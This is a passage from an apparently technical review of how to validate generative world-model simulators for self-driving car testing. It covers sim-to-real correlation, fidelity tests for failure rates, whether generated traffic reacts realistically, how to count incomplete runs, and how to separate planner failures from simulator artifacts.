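The simulator in the robot experiment was poor, and using 200 paired runs with 400 extra simulations reduced the variance by only 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small neural network to predict the real result from the simulated one and the robot's commanded speed. This raised the correlation to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 pairs, and the final variance was only about 6% below the original.

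The road result came from a simulator that reconstructed recorded drives. The same driving software had made those recordings, so the simulated car was likely to follow nearly the same path. Nobody has shown that a world model generating new streets would reach a correlation of 0.995. The extra simulations must also come from the same mix of situations as the road runs. If a tester adds 781 runs that WM-Cov chose for their risk, the correction treats the road sample as unusually easy and makes the estimate too pessimistic.

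The ρ in this formula also differs from the correlation that Xiaomi reports. Xiaomi compared six versions with one another, while Luo and colleagues compared many runs of one version. A simulator can rank versions well and still predict poorly which junctions will give a particular version trouble.

Luo and colleagues limit their claims to averages and leave rare, severe outcomes to future work. The formula shows why the method would not help much with crashes. For a crash rate, F is 1 if a run ends in a crash and 0 otherwise. If none of the 138 road runs ends in a crash, every F is zero, so the estimated relationship between F and G is zero, and so is β. The estimated crash rate is then zero however many crashes occur in simulation.

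### Testing whether two failure rates agree

Risk estimation fidelity, which Zhao and colleagues propose, applies directly to failure rates. The tester chooses a tolerance ε and a small probability α, and the simulator passes if

Pr(|θ̂ₛ − θ̂ᵣ| < ε) > 1 − α

Here θ̂ᵣ is the failure probability estimated from road tests, and θ̂ₛ is the estimate from simulation. The two can differ because of chance in either sample or because the simulator is biased. More runs reduce the effect of chance, but reducing the bias requires a better simulator.

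In their example, a failure means a near miss, the tolerance is 0.02, or two percentage points, and the required confidence is 95%. The car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios, a rate of 3.4%. The simulator produces 45 in 2,000, or 2.25%. The difference is 0.0115, and its standard error is

√(0.034 × 0.966/500 + 0.0225 × 0.9775/2,000) ≈ 0.0088

If the difference follows a normal distribution with these values, it has an 83% probability of lying within the tolerance, and the simulator fails. Zhao and colleagues then suppose that the tester tries more runs and, when that isn't enough, improves the simulator.

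| Attempt | Near misses in simulation | Rate | Probability of a difference under 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original simulator | 45 in 2,000 | 2.25% | 83% |
| Original simulator, more runs | 102 in 4,000 | 2.55% | 91% |
| Improved simulator | 58 in 2,000 | 2.90% | 95.1% |

The improved simulator barely passes. With 57 near misses instead of 58, the probability would have been 94.6%, and the simulator would have failed. The tester has also compared every attempt with the same 500 road scenarios. Repeatedly adjusting a simulator to match one sample may fit it to chance features of that sample, so the tester should check the final version against road data not used in the adjustments.

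Most of the uncertainty comes from the road data. With a tolerance of one percentage point, even a simulator with exactly the right rate and unlimited runs would reach only 78% confidence when compared with 500 road scenarios. It would need about 1,260 road scenarios to pass.

After the simulator passes, Zhao and colleagues run 50,000 simulated scenarios and get 1,415 near misses. The 95% confidence interval for the simulator's near-miss rate is narrow, at 2.69% to 2.98%, but the test allowed that rate to differ from the road estimate by up to two percentage points. The original 500 road scenarios alone put the real rate between about 1.8% and 5.0%, a narrower range than the tolerance allows. Zhao and colleagues say that using the simulated results to assess the car requires further evidence, such as the quality of the simulator's physical models, and leave how to combine this evidence to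 future work.

### From near misses to crashes

A tolerance that is reasonable for near misses is far too loose for crashes. Suppose the car crashes in one of every 100,000 real scenarios and the tolerance is 0.02. A simulator in which it never crashes passes, because its crash rate is off by only 0.00001. A simulator in which it crashes a thousand times too often also passes. A much smaller tolerance doesn't solve the problem, because 500 road scenarios will probably contain no crashes. A simulator that also produces none will then seem to match the road exactly, even though, by the zero-failure bound, the road data can't rule out a crash rate of 0.6%. Zhao and colleagues warn that their normal approximation doesn't work for such rare failures.

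Near misses are common enough to compare between simulation and the road, but developers can use them to predict crashes only if the same share become crashes in both. Suppose 3.4% of scenarios end in a near miss both on the road and in simulation. On the road, one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash. In simulation, where the brakes work slightly too well, only one in 10,000 does. The near-miss rates match, but the crash rate is 34 per million scenarios on the road and 3.4 per million in simulation.

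To confirm that no more than one near miss in 1,000 becomes a crash, a tester would need about 3,000 near misses without a crash. With near misses in 3.4% of road scenarios, that takes about 88,000 scenarios. Engineers can check part of this on a closed track, where they can measure braking and steering at the car's limits in the last moments before a collision without endangering anyone.

### Equal rates, different failures

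Failure rates in simulation and on the road can match even if different faults cause them. Urtasun gives the example of a planner that brakes hard in simulation because it detects imaginary pedestrians in crowds, and on the road because it mistakes pieces of burst tyre for obstacles. Engineers who fix the fault they find in simulation would leave the road fault in place.

Paired runs can expose this. In the following invented results for 1,000 scenarios, the planner fails 30 times in each world.

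| | Fails on the road | Passes on the road |
|---|---|---|
| Fails in simulation | 3 | 27 |
| Passes in simulation | 27 | 943 |

The failure rate is 3% both in simulation and on the road, and the verdicts agree in 94.6% of scenarios. But the simulator found only 3 of the 30 road failures. A simulator that passed every run would have found none of them, yet its verdicts would have agreed with the road results more often, in 97% of scenarios.

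Lambertenghi and colleagues call for benchmarks that publish this full table, because the two kinds of disagreement have different consequences. The 27 scenarios that the planner passes only in simulation create false confidence, while the 27 it fails only in simulation are false alarms, which waste engineers' time but don't endanger anyone. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that risk estimation fidelity doesn't distinguish between the two and suggest changing this.

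Few studies measure whether simulated and real results agree on safety. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, covering conventional as well as generative simulators, and 132 of them compare simulated and real results directly or in matched conditions. Most of the measurements concern steps that come before a safety outcome: 107 studies measure sensor data or perception, such as whether a detector finds the same cars in simulated and real images, and 96 measure driving behaviour, such as speed or path. Only 34 measure safety outcomes, including 26 that report collisions and 3 that report near misses or safety distances.

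Perception and behaviour affect safety, but Lambertenghi and colleagues argue that researchers have to test each link. Sharper images may not change the planner's decisions, while a small delay can cause a collision if the planner is already braking at the last moment. Only three studies measured perception, behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety together, and those did not necessarily trace an error from one to the next.

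Simulated results that match the road may also stop matching when the driving system or simulator changes. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out that retraining the planner or replacing a sensor model can change which differences matter, and that an update may make a simulator more accurate in some conditions and less in others. They propose experiments comparing full revalidation with a smaller set of targeted road tests, to find out how much driving the smaller set saves and how many important disagreements it misses.

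## Does generated traffic react to the planner as real traffic would?

When the ego vehicle pulls out, an oncoming driver may brake, carry on or fail to notice. In a closed-loop test, the simulator must generate that response, and the planner's result often depends on it. Cui and colleagues accept a run as evidence if an auditor finds the interaction plausible. Those who want the simulator accredited first would also ask for measurements, because a reaction can look natural and still be wrong.

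### A cut-in with a 6-metre gap

Suppose the ego vehicle changes lanes and ends up 6 metres ahead of a car that is travelling 5 m/s (18 km/h) faster. The ego vehicle keeps a steady speed, so the driver behind has to brake. During that driver's reaction time t, the gap shrinks by 5t metres. To lose the extra 5 m/s in the distance that remains, the car behind must brake at

a = 5² / (2 × (6 − 5t))

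| Reaction time | Gap when braking begins | Braking needed | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 s | 4.5 m | 2.8 m/s² | Moderate braking |
| 0.6 s | 3.0 m | 4.2 m/s² | Hard braking |
| 0.9 s | 1.5 m | 8.3 m/s² | About the limit of a car's brakes on a dry road |
| 1.0 s | 1.0 m | 12.5 m/s² | Crash |

The planner does the same thing in every row, so whether it passes depends on how quickly the simulated drivers react. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, cite research that puts drivers' perception and reaction times at around a second. A driver who has noticed the ego vehicle drifting towards the line may respond sooner, but a simulator in which everyone responds in 0.3 seconds would pass a planner that causes crashes.

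Simulated reaction times often result from engineering choices unrelated to how people react. DriveArena's Traffic Manager updates every car ten times a second from exact positions, so a background driver could begin braking after a tenth of a second unless the developers add a delay. Learned traffic models may instead respond late, because many predict several steps at a time and carry them out before using new observations. *ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for such models, had them make a new prediction every half second in its main tests. More frequent predictions generally led to fewer collisions, though errors also built up faster in some models.

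### Moving with the planner and reacting to it

When the ego vehicle turns left, a simulator has to turn the camera view with it and make other road users respond to the turn. A simulator can render the view well but still model those responses badly. The Vista and Epona results concerned only the ego vehicle's movement.

The world model *ReSim* (Yang, Chitta and colleagues, 2025) mainly improves that movement. Yang, Chitta and colleagues wanted a model that could follow unsafe commands, which are scarce in recordings of people driving. They combined about 4 million clips of web driving video and 85,000 clips from recorded drives with 88,000 clips from the hand-built simulator CARLA. In CARLA, one program drove competently and another chose its steering and speed at random, which supplied examples of unsafe driving.

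The researchers then tested ReSim on 540 samples from a dataset it had not trained on. The difference between the commanded path and the path in the video was 0.86 when ReSim was trained with the CARLA clips and 1.18 without them, compared with 1.89 for Vista. The difference was 0.58 for real footage, so much of ReSim's difference may be measurement error. These commands came from competent human drivers. For unsafe commands, the researchers asked people to vote on realism and path-following, and ReSim got the most votes.

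The CARLA clips, however, are a weak source of human reactions. *CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the other drivers in such simulators as rule-based and rigid. ReSim could learn from these clips how a street looks from a car that is leaving the road, but not how a startled driver in the next lane would react.

Traffic can also ignore the planner completely. *BirdDreams* (Seo, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports that NVIDIA's original OmniDreams takes the movements of surrounding vehicles as an input, so any reactions have to come from a separate traffic model. If a tester supplies movements from a recorded drive instead, the test is a replay, and in the cut-in example the car behind would never brake. ReactSim-Bench contains 2,636 situations in which the ego vehicle departs from the recording in a way that calls for a response. When the other vehicles followed their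 recorded paths, there was a collision with the ego vehicle in 83% of these situations.

### Traffic that yields too readily

Developers usually treat fewer collisions as an improvement, which can reward traffic that yields too readily. Yan and colleagues forced the ego vehicle into other lanes and measured how often the car behind slowed down. The car slowed in 12.5% of cases with Vista and in 82% with CausalDrive, which accepts a text description of how people are driving and was given the prompt "Polite". The researchers scored the other 18% as false collisions, so a model in which traffic always gave way would have received a perfect score.

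They don't report how often human drivers yield, and this would be hard to estimate from their collection of recorded cut-ins, because it includes a cut-in only if the car behind braked noticeably or the time to collision dropped suddenly.

How aggressively the simulated traffic drives can matter more than a new version of the planner. *Apollo World* (2026) reports that, in a selection of busy scenes, the ego vehicle's collision rate was 3.8% with default traffic, 2.1% with the most conservative traffic and 15.6% with the most aggressive. These figures don't show which traffic is closest to a real city's. Compared with replay, reactive traffic also removed 87% of collisions in ordinary scenes and 94% in dangerous ones. Many of these must have been replay artifacts, but even an attentive person might have failed to avoid some of them.

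Even from accurate recordings, a model can learn to make traffic yield too readily. People tend to cut in when the driver behind is already slowing down or has waved them in. A model that cannot detect those cues learns only that drivers yield after a cut-in, so it may generate yielding traffic even when the planner cuts in without checking. In their work on counterfactuals, Zhang and colleagues state that, in general, predicting what follows an action is the same as predicting its effect only if the recorded choice of action carried no information beyond what the model receives.

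Letting the simulator drive every car hides how poorly its traffic reacts to an outside planner. In ReactSim-Bench, cars driven by the three best traffic models were at fault in about 0.14 collisions with the ego vehicle per situation when an outside planner controlled it, but only about 0.01 when the same models controlled it too. Zhang and colleagues point out that a model in control of every car can coordinate them to avoid collisions, which it can't do with an outside planner. Coordination may not explain the whole difference, because the researchers also chose the outside planner's paths to create conflicts.

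Close agreement with recordings did not guarantee good reactions either. The model MTR strayed 2.5 metres from the recorded paths on average, compared with 1.9 for CTG, but it had 0.15 collisions per situation to CTG's 0.62. ReactSim-Bench scores avoidance, legality and physical feasibility, so it can detect traffic that fails to react but not traffic that reacts better than people do.

### Braking for a move that nobody has seen

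A simulated driver may brake for a lane change before the ego vehicle has begun it if the model generates several seconds of video at once and is given the planner's intended path for the whole period. *ReactDrive* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which was developed to make traffic more responsive, estimates the other vehicles' positions for the next 4.8 seconds from the past frames and the complete ego path. A car's position after half a second can therefore depend on what the ego vehicle will do after three seconds.

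Yan and colleagues note that standard video diffusion models let every frame draw on later frames. CausalDrive and BirdDreams generate video in short chunks and prevent each chunk from using later ones, but frames within a chunk still share information, so generated traffic could react slightly too early. A driver who normally takes 1.0 second to react might need to brake at 12.5 m/s² to avoid a crash. With half a second's warning, the same driver needs only 3.6 m/s², and the crash no longer happens.

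Testers can check, without any recordings, whether simulated traffic reacts to the ego vehicle's plan before the vehicle carries it out. They run the simulator twice with the same seed and starting state. The ego vehicle drives identically for two seconds in both runs, then cuts in during one and stays in its lane in the other. The traffic should match for those two seconds, apart from small numerical differences. If the car behind slows during that time only in the run with the cut-in, it has responded to the plan.

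### Traffic steered towards a crash

Ordinary generation may take a very large number of runs to produce a rare reaction. *STRESSDREAM* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches for one deliberately. Once the opening frames and the ego vehicle's actions are set, a diffusion model's initial random noise determines what happens. For Vista, that noise consists of about 920,000 numbers, which *STRESSDREAM* adjusts in 20 steps. At each step, a vision-language model scores how well the resulting video matches a description such as "a collision occurs". Another score keeps the numbers statistically similar to ordinary noise, because unusual noise tends to produce implausible video.

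StressDream's driving experiments used 100 clips covering eight kinds of safety-critical event, and 200 more in which a collision was imminent. StressDream produced the requested events more successfully than picking the best of several random videos with the same computing budget. When the researchers steered a version of Vista that had never trained on collisions, it could not produce them, which supports their claim that StressDream finds outcomes already possible under the model. The paper's headline result, a rise in detected failures from 54% to 94%, appears to come from robot-arm tasks.

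But "plausible" here means plausible under the model, and Seo and colleagues warn that this doesn't imply physical plausibility. The requested events had happened in the recordings, so the generated traffic could have been compared with how the other drivers actually moved. Instead, an automated evaluator scored the video's quality and how well it matched the description.

A steered crash is worth investigating, but its frequency is unknown, and in some cases no planner could have avoided it, for instance if an oncoming car swerves across at the last moment. A tester can learn more from the crash by working out what the other driver had to do for it to happen. In the cut-in, the driver had to take longer than about 0.9 seconds to react. If recordings show that a third of drivers take longer than that in similar conditions, the planner has a serious fault. If the crash requires a reaction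 time of ten seconds, it reveals much less about the planner.

### Judged plausible or compared with people

BirdDreams, from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST, generates a camera video together with an overhead video that shows vehicles as coloured boxes on a road plan, covering a square about 69 metres across. The overhead view has a constant scale and vehicles rarely hide one another in it, which should make their movements easier to learn. The two videos influence each other during generation, so the camera view can use vehicle positions from the overhead view, and the overhead view can use details such as traffic lights from the camera view. In one example, a following car slows after the ego vehicle cuts into its lane.

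To test how generated traffic reacts, Seo and colleagues gave BirdDreams and a version of OmniDreams the same opening frames, road layout and altered ego path, and had both predict the other vehicles. Twenty-five people made 375 comparisons between the resulting videos. They judged the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of comparisons and in OmniDreams in 24%, and rated the rest as ties. When they preferred one video, they also listed faults in the other. They listed traffic failing to react as a fault of BirdDreams in 11% of all comparisons and of OmniDreams in 19%.

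ReactDrive did even better with its judges, who preferred its reactions to those of five other models in 96% of 623 comparisons. Wang and colleagues also compared the other vehicles' paths with recorded ones, and ReactDrive had the smallest errors. They could make this comparison only where the ego vehicle repeated its recorded movement, because the recordings don't show how other vehicles would have responded if it had moved differently.

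The evaluations of ReSim, StressDream and BirdDreams rely on people or an AI model to judge generated videos. None of them compares reactions to a changed ego movement with recorded human reactions. Human judges are good at noticing a car that slides sideways or vanishes, but they are much less likely to notice that a driver braked 0.7 seconds too soon, which is the difference between the first and last rows of the cut-in table. When judges choose the better of two videos, both may still be wrong.

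### A test with matched recordings

No recording can show how the same driver would have responded to two different moves at the same moment. Zhang and colleagues avoided this problem in CARLA by rerunning the same simulated world with different actions by the ego vehicle, which gave them 186 cases with a known alternative outcome. The other vehicles followed fixed scripts, so the experiment did not test reactions. A similar design could test them if recordings of comparable events replaced the scripts.

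A tester would collect recorded cut-ins with, say, a gap of 5 to 7 metres and a closing speed of 4 to 6 m/s. For each, the tester notes when the driver behind began to brake, how hard, and whether they swerved or failed to yield. The simulator starts just before each cut-in and runs twice with the same seed, once with the ego vehicle staying in its lane and once with it making the recorded cut-in. The difference between the two runs is the simulated driver's reaction. Repeating this with many seeds gives a range of reactions to compare with the recorded range.

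Every relevant road user should be in view when the test starts. When Zhang and colleagues gave Vista only the opening frames, it tended to leave out a car that later emerged from a side street. Fixing the seed would not guarantee that such a car appears in both runs.

The comparison has to cover the whole range, since an average can hide the slow drivers who cause the crashes. BirdDreams can produce a collision with one seed and none with another from the same start and the same ego path. That is reasonable because people differ too, but the collisions should occur in the right proportion. Checking this takes a fair number of recordings. For example, if 82 of 100 matched drivers yielded, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would be about 73% to 88%.

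The result would bear directly on whether plausible runs should count as evidence. If the simulated drivers mostly reacted in 0.3 seconds and the recorded ones in about a second, the crash-free runs would be poor evidence, however natural they looked. If the two ranges of reaction times agreed, there would be much less reason to reject plausible runs of that manoeuvre, even if nobody had accredited the simulator for anything else.

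Recordings of human cut-ins only partly show how people would respond to a driverless car. In *Why world models must do more than simulate*, Lou, chief technology officer of the robotaxi company Pony.ai, argues that data on human driving can teach a model how people respond to other people, but that developers have to observe how people respond to an AI driver. Robotaxi companies are well placed to do this because their cars record those responses every day. However, they will still have few recordings of how people respond to the strangest things a faulty planner might do.

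### Comparing two planners

Suppose planner A crashes after cutting into the 6-metre gap, and a developer wants to know whether planner B is safer. A's crash is evidence only about A, so the developer has to generate the situation again with B in control. The starting point determines what the new run tests. If the run starts well before the lane change, B may wait for a larger gap and never face the danger, which is a real advantage. If it starts with the ego vehicle already in the gap, it tests how B handles a situation B might never have created.

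Using the same seed for both planners makes the comparison fairer only until they act differently, after which the two runs may soon have little in common. A fair comparison therefore uses each planner's failure rate over the whole scenario family, with both starting from the same set of situations.

Those situations should not come from one planner's failures. Suppose planners A and B each fail in 200 of 10,000 starting situations, or 2%, and their failures are unrelated. If the developer tests B only on the 200 situations where A failed, B will fail in about four and seem fifty times safer, although the two planners fail equally often across all 10,000. Using StressDream to search only for situations where A crashes would create the same bias.

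Unrealistic reactions can also reverse the ranking of two planners. Suppose that in 1,000 merges, planner A forces its way into a short gap 100 times, while planner B never does but crashes five times for other reasons. If 98% of simulated drivers brake in time, A crashes twice and looks safer than B. If only 80% of real drivers would brake in time, A would crash 20 times in the same merges on real roads, and B would be the safer planner.

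Developers can check how much a ranking of planners depends on the simulated traffic by testing the same planners in different kinds of traffic. *Driving is a Game* (2025) tests planners with recorded traffic, with rule-based drivers who adjust their speed along their lane, and with a model trained on human driving. If the ranking is the same with all three, the developer has some reason to trust it. If it changes, only data on how real traffic reacts can show which planner is safer.

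## What a run counts for when the requested scenario only partly occurs

A planner's failure rate over a scenario family is its failures divided by its runs. Both numbers depend on how the tester counts requests that didn't go as intended. A request to a closed-loop generative simulator can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The run completes with the requested condition | How this planner handled the condition | How another planner would handle it |
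| The run completes without the requested condition | How the planner handled what occurred instead | How it handles the requested condition |
| The run breaks off | What happened up to that point | How the situation would have ended |
| The simulator produces images but the planner never responds | That part of the test setup, or the planner's software, stopped working | How the planner drives |

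The second outcome is a conditioning failure, which WM-Cov does not count as evidence. Cui and colleagues' example supports a narrower rule. If a tester asks for a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night and gets a daytime street with only cars, the run shouldn't count towards rainy nights. But if the planner crashes on that daytime street, the tester has good reason to record the crash under the conditions that occurred.

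In a closed loop, the planner can also prevent the requested condition, for example by rushing through the junction before the pedestrian reaches the crossing. A tester who discards such runs removes some of the planner's most reckless driving from the results. When deciding whether a run counts, it is safer to check only the conditions that the planner can't influence, such as the weather and where the pedestrian starts, and to treat whether the encounter happens as a result of the test.

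A short run may still be complete. DriveArena ends a run when the car crashes, so a three-second record may cover the whole run.

### The DriveArena matrix

Cui and colleagues measured how often requests to DriveArena produced a complete closed-loop trace. They tested UniAD and VAD in runs of 5.0 and 7.5 seconds with six prompts: cloudy weather (the default), a rainy dusk, a rainy night with obstructed views, a foggy dawn with cyclists, a lane closed for construction, and an aggressive cut-in with a crosswalk. They made 15 requests for each of the 24 combinations of system, run length and prompt.

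| Planner | Run length | Requests | Complete | Partial | Completion rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 84 | 6 | 93% |
| UniAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 58 | 32 | 64% |
| VAD | 5.0 s | 90 | 90 | 0 | 100% |
| VAD | 7.5 s | 90 | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| Total | | 360 | 304 | 56 | 84% |

Longer runs ended early more often, and the extra planner calls alone don't explain the difference. At two calls per simulated second, a 5-second run needs ten responses and a 7.5-second run needs fifteen. If every call were equally likely to end the run, VAD's 18 partial runs at 7.5 seconds would imply about 12 at 5 seconds, but there were none. The interruptions seem to have come mostly after the first five seconds.

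One possible reason is that the cars had by then reached a junction. In DriveArena's original tests, Yang and colleagues found that both planners largely failed at the first junction where they had to turn. Another is a software fault that appears only in longer runs. Only the first would make the partial runs evidence against the planners, but Cui and colleagues don't report why each run broke off. Each prompt also appears to have been run on the same 15 routes, in which case three troublesome routes would be enough to produce all 18 of VAD's partial runs.

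Fifteen of UniAD's 32 partial runs at 7.5 seconds came from one combination, the default cloudy prompt, in which UniAD never responded. Cui and colleagues treat this as a failure of the simulation chain, not as evidence about UniAD's safety. That is plausible, because DriveArena's components can run on separate servers and exchange messages over a network, so a lost connection could make a working planner appear unresponsive. But the planner's own software could also have crashed, which would be a serious failure in a real car.

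A check on ten other routes makes a lasting incompatibility unlikely. Cui and colleagues made 80 more requests with the cloudy and rainy-dusk prompts, and 74 completed. UniAD completed 18 of its 20 runs at 7.5 seconds, so at least eight of its ten runs with the cloudy prompt completed.

The same check helps explain the other partial runs. Cui and colleagues matched the two planners' requests and found that both planners completed 36 of the 40 pairs. Together with the separate totals, this means that each planner's two partial runs at 7.5 seconds came from the same two requests. If the planners' partial runs were unrelated, the chance of this would be one in 190. Something about those requests probably caused the trouble. It could have been a simulator fault or a junction that neither planner could handle.

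### Completion is not safety

A complete trace means that the test ran to its end, whether or not the planner drove well, so VAD's higher number of completed runs doesn't show that it is a safer planner than UniAD. Cui and colleagues say that the matrix is not a safety ranking. Without the combination in which UniAD never responded, its completion rate at 7.5 seconds would be 58 of 75, or 77%, close to VAD's 80%. In DriveArena's original closed-loop tests, on four routes of about two minutes each, UniAD got further than VAD, covering 13.7% of the route on average compared with 4.6%.

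A run can also produce a complete trace without the requested condition appearing. Cui and colleagues did not independently evaluate whether the images matched their requests, so some of the 304 complete runs may have had no fog or no cyclists. The cut-in is especially doubtful because the Traffic Manager moves the cars, and a prompt alone would not make one cut in. The 84% is therefore an upper limit on the share of requests that produced a complete run with the requested condition.

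### Failure rates when runs are missing

Dropping incomplete runs is harmless only if they would have turned out much like the others. Suppose a tester requests 100 left turns, 20 of them with a short gap in the traffic. The planner would crash in half of the short-gap turns and none of the others, a failure rate of 10%. If the simulator stops half of the short-gap runs early at random, 90 complete runs remain, with five crashes, and the rate falls to 5.6%. If it stops the ten runs that would have crashed, perhaps because it can't render objects at very close range, the rate falls to zero. Running more tests would narrow the confidence interval but wouldn't correct the error.

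The tester can avoid guessing by calculating the lowest and highest possible rates. With N requests, f observed failures and m incomplete runs of unknown outcome, the failure rate over all the requests satisfies

f/N ≤ failure rate ≤ (f + m)/N

The lower bound is the failure rate if every incomplete run would have ended safely, and the upper bound is the rate if every one would have failed. Cui and colleagues did not report crashes for the matrix, but if UniAD had none in its 58 complete runs at 7.5 seconds, dropping the other 32 runs would give a failure rate of zero. Over all 90 requests, the rate could be from 0 to 32/90, about 36%. If VAD had no crashes in its 72 complete runs, its range would be 0 to 20%. Because the ranges overlap, we could not tell from these results which planner was safer.

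The range narrows as engineers find out why runs ended early. If they can show that a lost network connection ended a run, for example, they can remove that run from the counts of both failures and requests.

| Incomplete runs explained by an unrelated cause | Still unresolved | Possible failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 0 to 32/90 (36%) |
| The 15 without a planner response | 17 | 0 to 17/75 (23%) |
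| 25 | 7 | 0 to 7/65 (11%) |
| All 32 | 0 | 0/58 (0%) |

Even the last row doesn't prove that the planner is safe, since 58 clean runs drawn at random would still be compatible with a failure rate of about 5%. The cause must also be unrelated to how dangerous the situation was. If the simulator runs out of memory whenever many vehicles are nearby, the planner didn't cause the failure, but removing those runs leaves too little heavy traffic in the sample, and the result would apply only to quieter streets.

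### Four rules for incomplete runs

Excluding runs in which the requested scenario only partly occurs is the simplest rule and the easiest to abuse. A tester who adopts it should at least publish how many runs they dropped for each planner and condition, so that readers can work out the bounds.

Repeating incomplete runs until they succeed fills every gap in the results, but it can also remove real failures. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), a study of perception faults in a conventional simulator, discards the log whenever the simulator crashes and repeats the test until it has the planned number of valid runs. Suppose the planner would cause a collision with 20% of seeds, and each collision crashes the simulator. Completing 90 runs would then take about 112 attempts, and all 90 would be clean. The 22 or so discarded attempts would be the only sign of trouble, and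 nobody could investigate them if the tester had deleted their logs.

*WZPlanner* (2026), which tests driving through roadworks in CARLA, has a stricter rule. A run that ends because the planner collides, gets stuck or leaves its route counts as complete, with a penalty. Only a failure of the simulator or test software leads to a rerun, with the same settings and seed. In the first frozen results, 211 of 228 routes had valid results for all four driving systems. After reruns, all 228 did, and the same systems led on driving score and on success rate.

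Keeping the seed prevents the tester from picking an easier one, but it may not reproduce the run. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) notes that several common simulators are significantly non-deterministic, and *Detecting and Mitigating Flakiness in REST API Fuzzing* (2026) cites a study in which about a third of driving scenarios in CARLA were potentially affected. A rerun with the same seed can therefore unfold differently. It is useful for diagnosing a fault, but a clean rerun doesn't prove that the first run would have ended well.

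A partial run counts as evidence for the part that ran. If the planner hits a car after three seconds and the simulator breaks down after five, the collision can be valid evidence. A partial run without a collision is harder to use. Four safe seconds of waiting at the line are little evidence about a turn that begins in the sixth second. If the tester divides crashes by total driving time, these safe seconds make the turn look less dangerous than it is. A better method is to calculate the crash rate separately for each half-second, using only the runs still in progress, though this also assumes that runs don't break off because of danger.

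The rule for when a run stops counting can also favour bad driving. *Grounding What Shapes the Plan* (2026) tests planners with AlpaSim's default rule, which stops counting a run at the first collision, the first departure from the road, or the moment the car is 4 metres from its recorded path. If a planner swerves 4 metres off that path and hits another car a second later, the collision isn't counted. *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number* (2026) scores a run that ends early by the fraction of its 200 steps completed, so a run that ends at step 150 scores 0.75 whether the car crashed or the software failed.

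*AETHER* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) counts part of a run and records what remains uncertain. Its simulator reconstructs recorded drives, and the paper treats a moment as trusted if the car is within 2 or 3 metres of the recorded path, depending on the planner, and its heading is within 10 degrees. Li and colleagues set the distance for the planners UniAD and VAD by checking how well each still detected objects. About 78% of moments were trusted. Across 656 runs, the planner was at fault under the simulator's rules in 139 collisions, and about 64% of these happened at trusted moments. The paper attributes the collisions at trusted moments to the planner and reports the rest separately.

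Counting only collisions at trusted moments would have changed the ranking. VAD had 46 at-fault collisions and another planner, TransFuser, had 32. But only 51% of VAD's happened at trusted moments, compared with 79% of TransFuser's, which leaves about 23 for VAD and 25 for TransFuser. VAD's stricter distance limit may explain part of this change. Leaving out the other collisions can also hide crashes that a planner caused by straying far from the recorded path.

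**Counting incomplete runs as unresolved** keeps each one in the denominator and widens the bounds until someone establishes its cause. But unresolved runs limit how low a failure rate the campaign can show. If 16% of requests stay unresolved (56 of 360, for example), the upper bound can't fall below 16%, however many runs the tester adds. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 under this rule, the tester would have to leave fewer than one request in 1,000 unresolved.

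The most defensible policy is to treat every incomplete run as unresolved at first, count any valid failure that occurred before it broke off, and remove a run only when the logs establish an unrelated cause. Reruns can help find the cause, but the first attempt should stay on the record. This standard is demanding, but it gives developers a reason to repair the simulator and keep good logs.

No campaign should let a failed run count as a pass. Wei, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *When Shared Rollouts Fail in Defensive Driving Evaluation*, found that this happened in NAVSIM, a benchmark that scores planned paths against recorded human driving. NAVSIM excuses a planner from certain checks if the human driver also failed them. With one combination of software versions, a numerical error sent the simulated paths of both planner and human kilometres off the road, so the scoring program excused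 almost everything. A planner that drove straight ahead and ignored other traffic scored 79.6, and the human driver scored 74.0. With a calculation that avoided the error, the planner scored 13.3 and the human 88.9.

### What to log

To apply any of these rules fairly, the tester needs a record of every attempt, including failed ones. The record should give the planner, prompt, route, seed, requested length, attempt number and versions of all the supporting software, since a change in software versions alone reversed the ranking in NAVSIM. It should also include the time of each image and each planner response, so that engineers could tell whether UniAD received images and failed to respond or never received them.

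Each record also needs to include the reason the run ended. *VectorWorld* (2026), a learned driving simulator, has four possible reasons: a collision, leaving the route, completing the route, or running out of time. A test campaign needs additional codes for faults in the image generator, the traffic simulator, the planner's software and the connections between them, and one for unknown causes.

The tester should save the positions and speeds of nearby road users until each run ends, to check whether incomplete runs tend to be more dangerous. If runs that stopped at six seconds had much smaller gaps to other cars at that point than runs that continued, the missing results are probably worse than the recorded ones. If the gaps were similar, dropping the incomplete runs is easier to defend, although this check could still miss a fault that occurs only in the last instant before a crash.

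## Telling planner failures from simulator artifacts and repeats

More than half of the dangerous-looking events in one of WM-Cov's experiments were artifacts. Cui and colleagues took 1,219 events from the logs of the traffic simulators TeraSim and SUMO. *TeraSim* (2025) presents TeraSim as a platform for finding unanticipated unsafe events. Cui and colleagues labelled 230 of the events as valid failures, 299 as valid safety-critical events without a confirmed failure, and 690 as artifacts. A tester who counted every event as a failure would have reported more than five times the number of valid failures.

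### Choosing 100 traces from two pools

Cui and colleagues compared six ways of choosing 100 traces from this pool. They repeated the comparison on the pool they had built to imitate a world model's output. That pool mixes valid failures and near misses with duplicates and artifacts. Neither pool contains video from an actual world model.

| Selection method | TeraSim: valid failures | TeraSim: artifacts | TeraSim: coverage | Mixed: valid failures | Mixed: artifacts | Mixed: coverage |
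|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15 | 55 | 0.236 | 71 | 7 | 0.467 |
| Scenario tags | 17 | 58 | 0.243 | 60 | 8 | 0.514 |
| Coverage only | 17 | 58 | 0.243 | 47 | 2 | 0.514 |
| Risk only | 100 | 0 | 0.092 | 61 | 25 | 0.410 |
| Realism only | 100 | 0 | 0.150 | 70 | 0 | 0.321 |
| WM-Cov | 99 | 0 | 0.229 | 76 | 0 | 0.487 |

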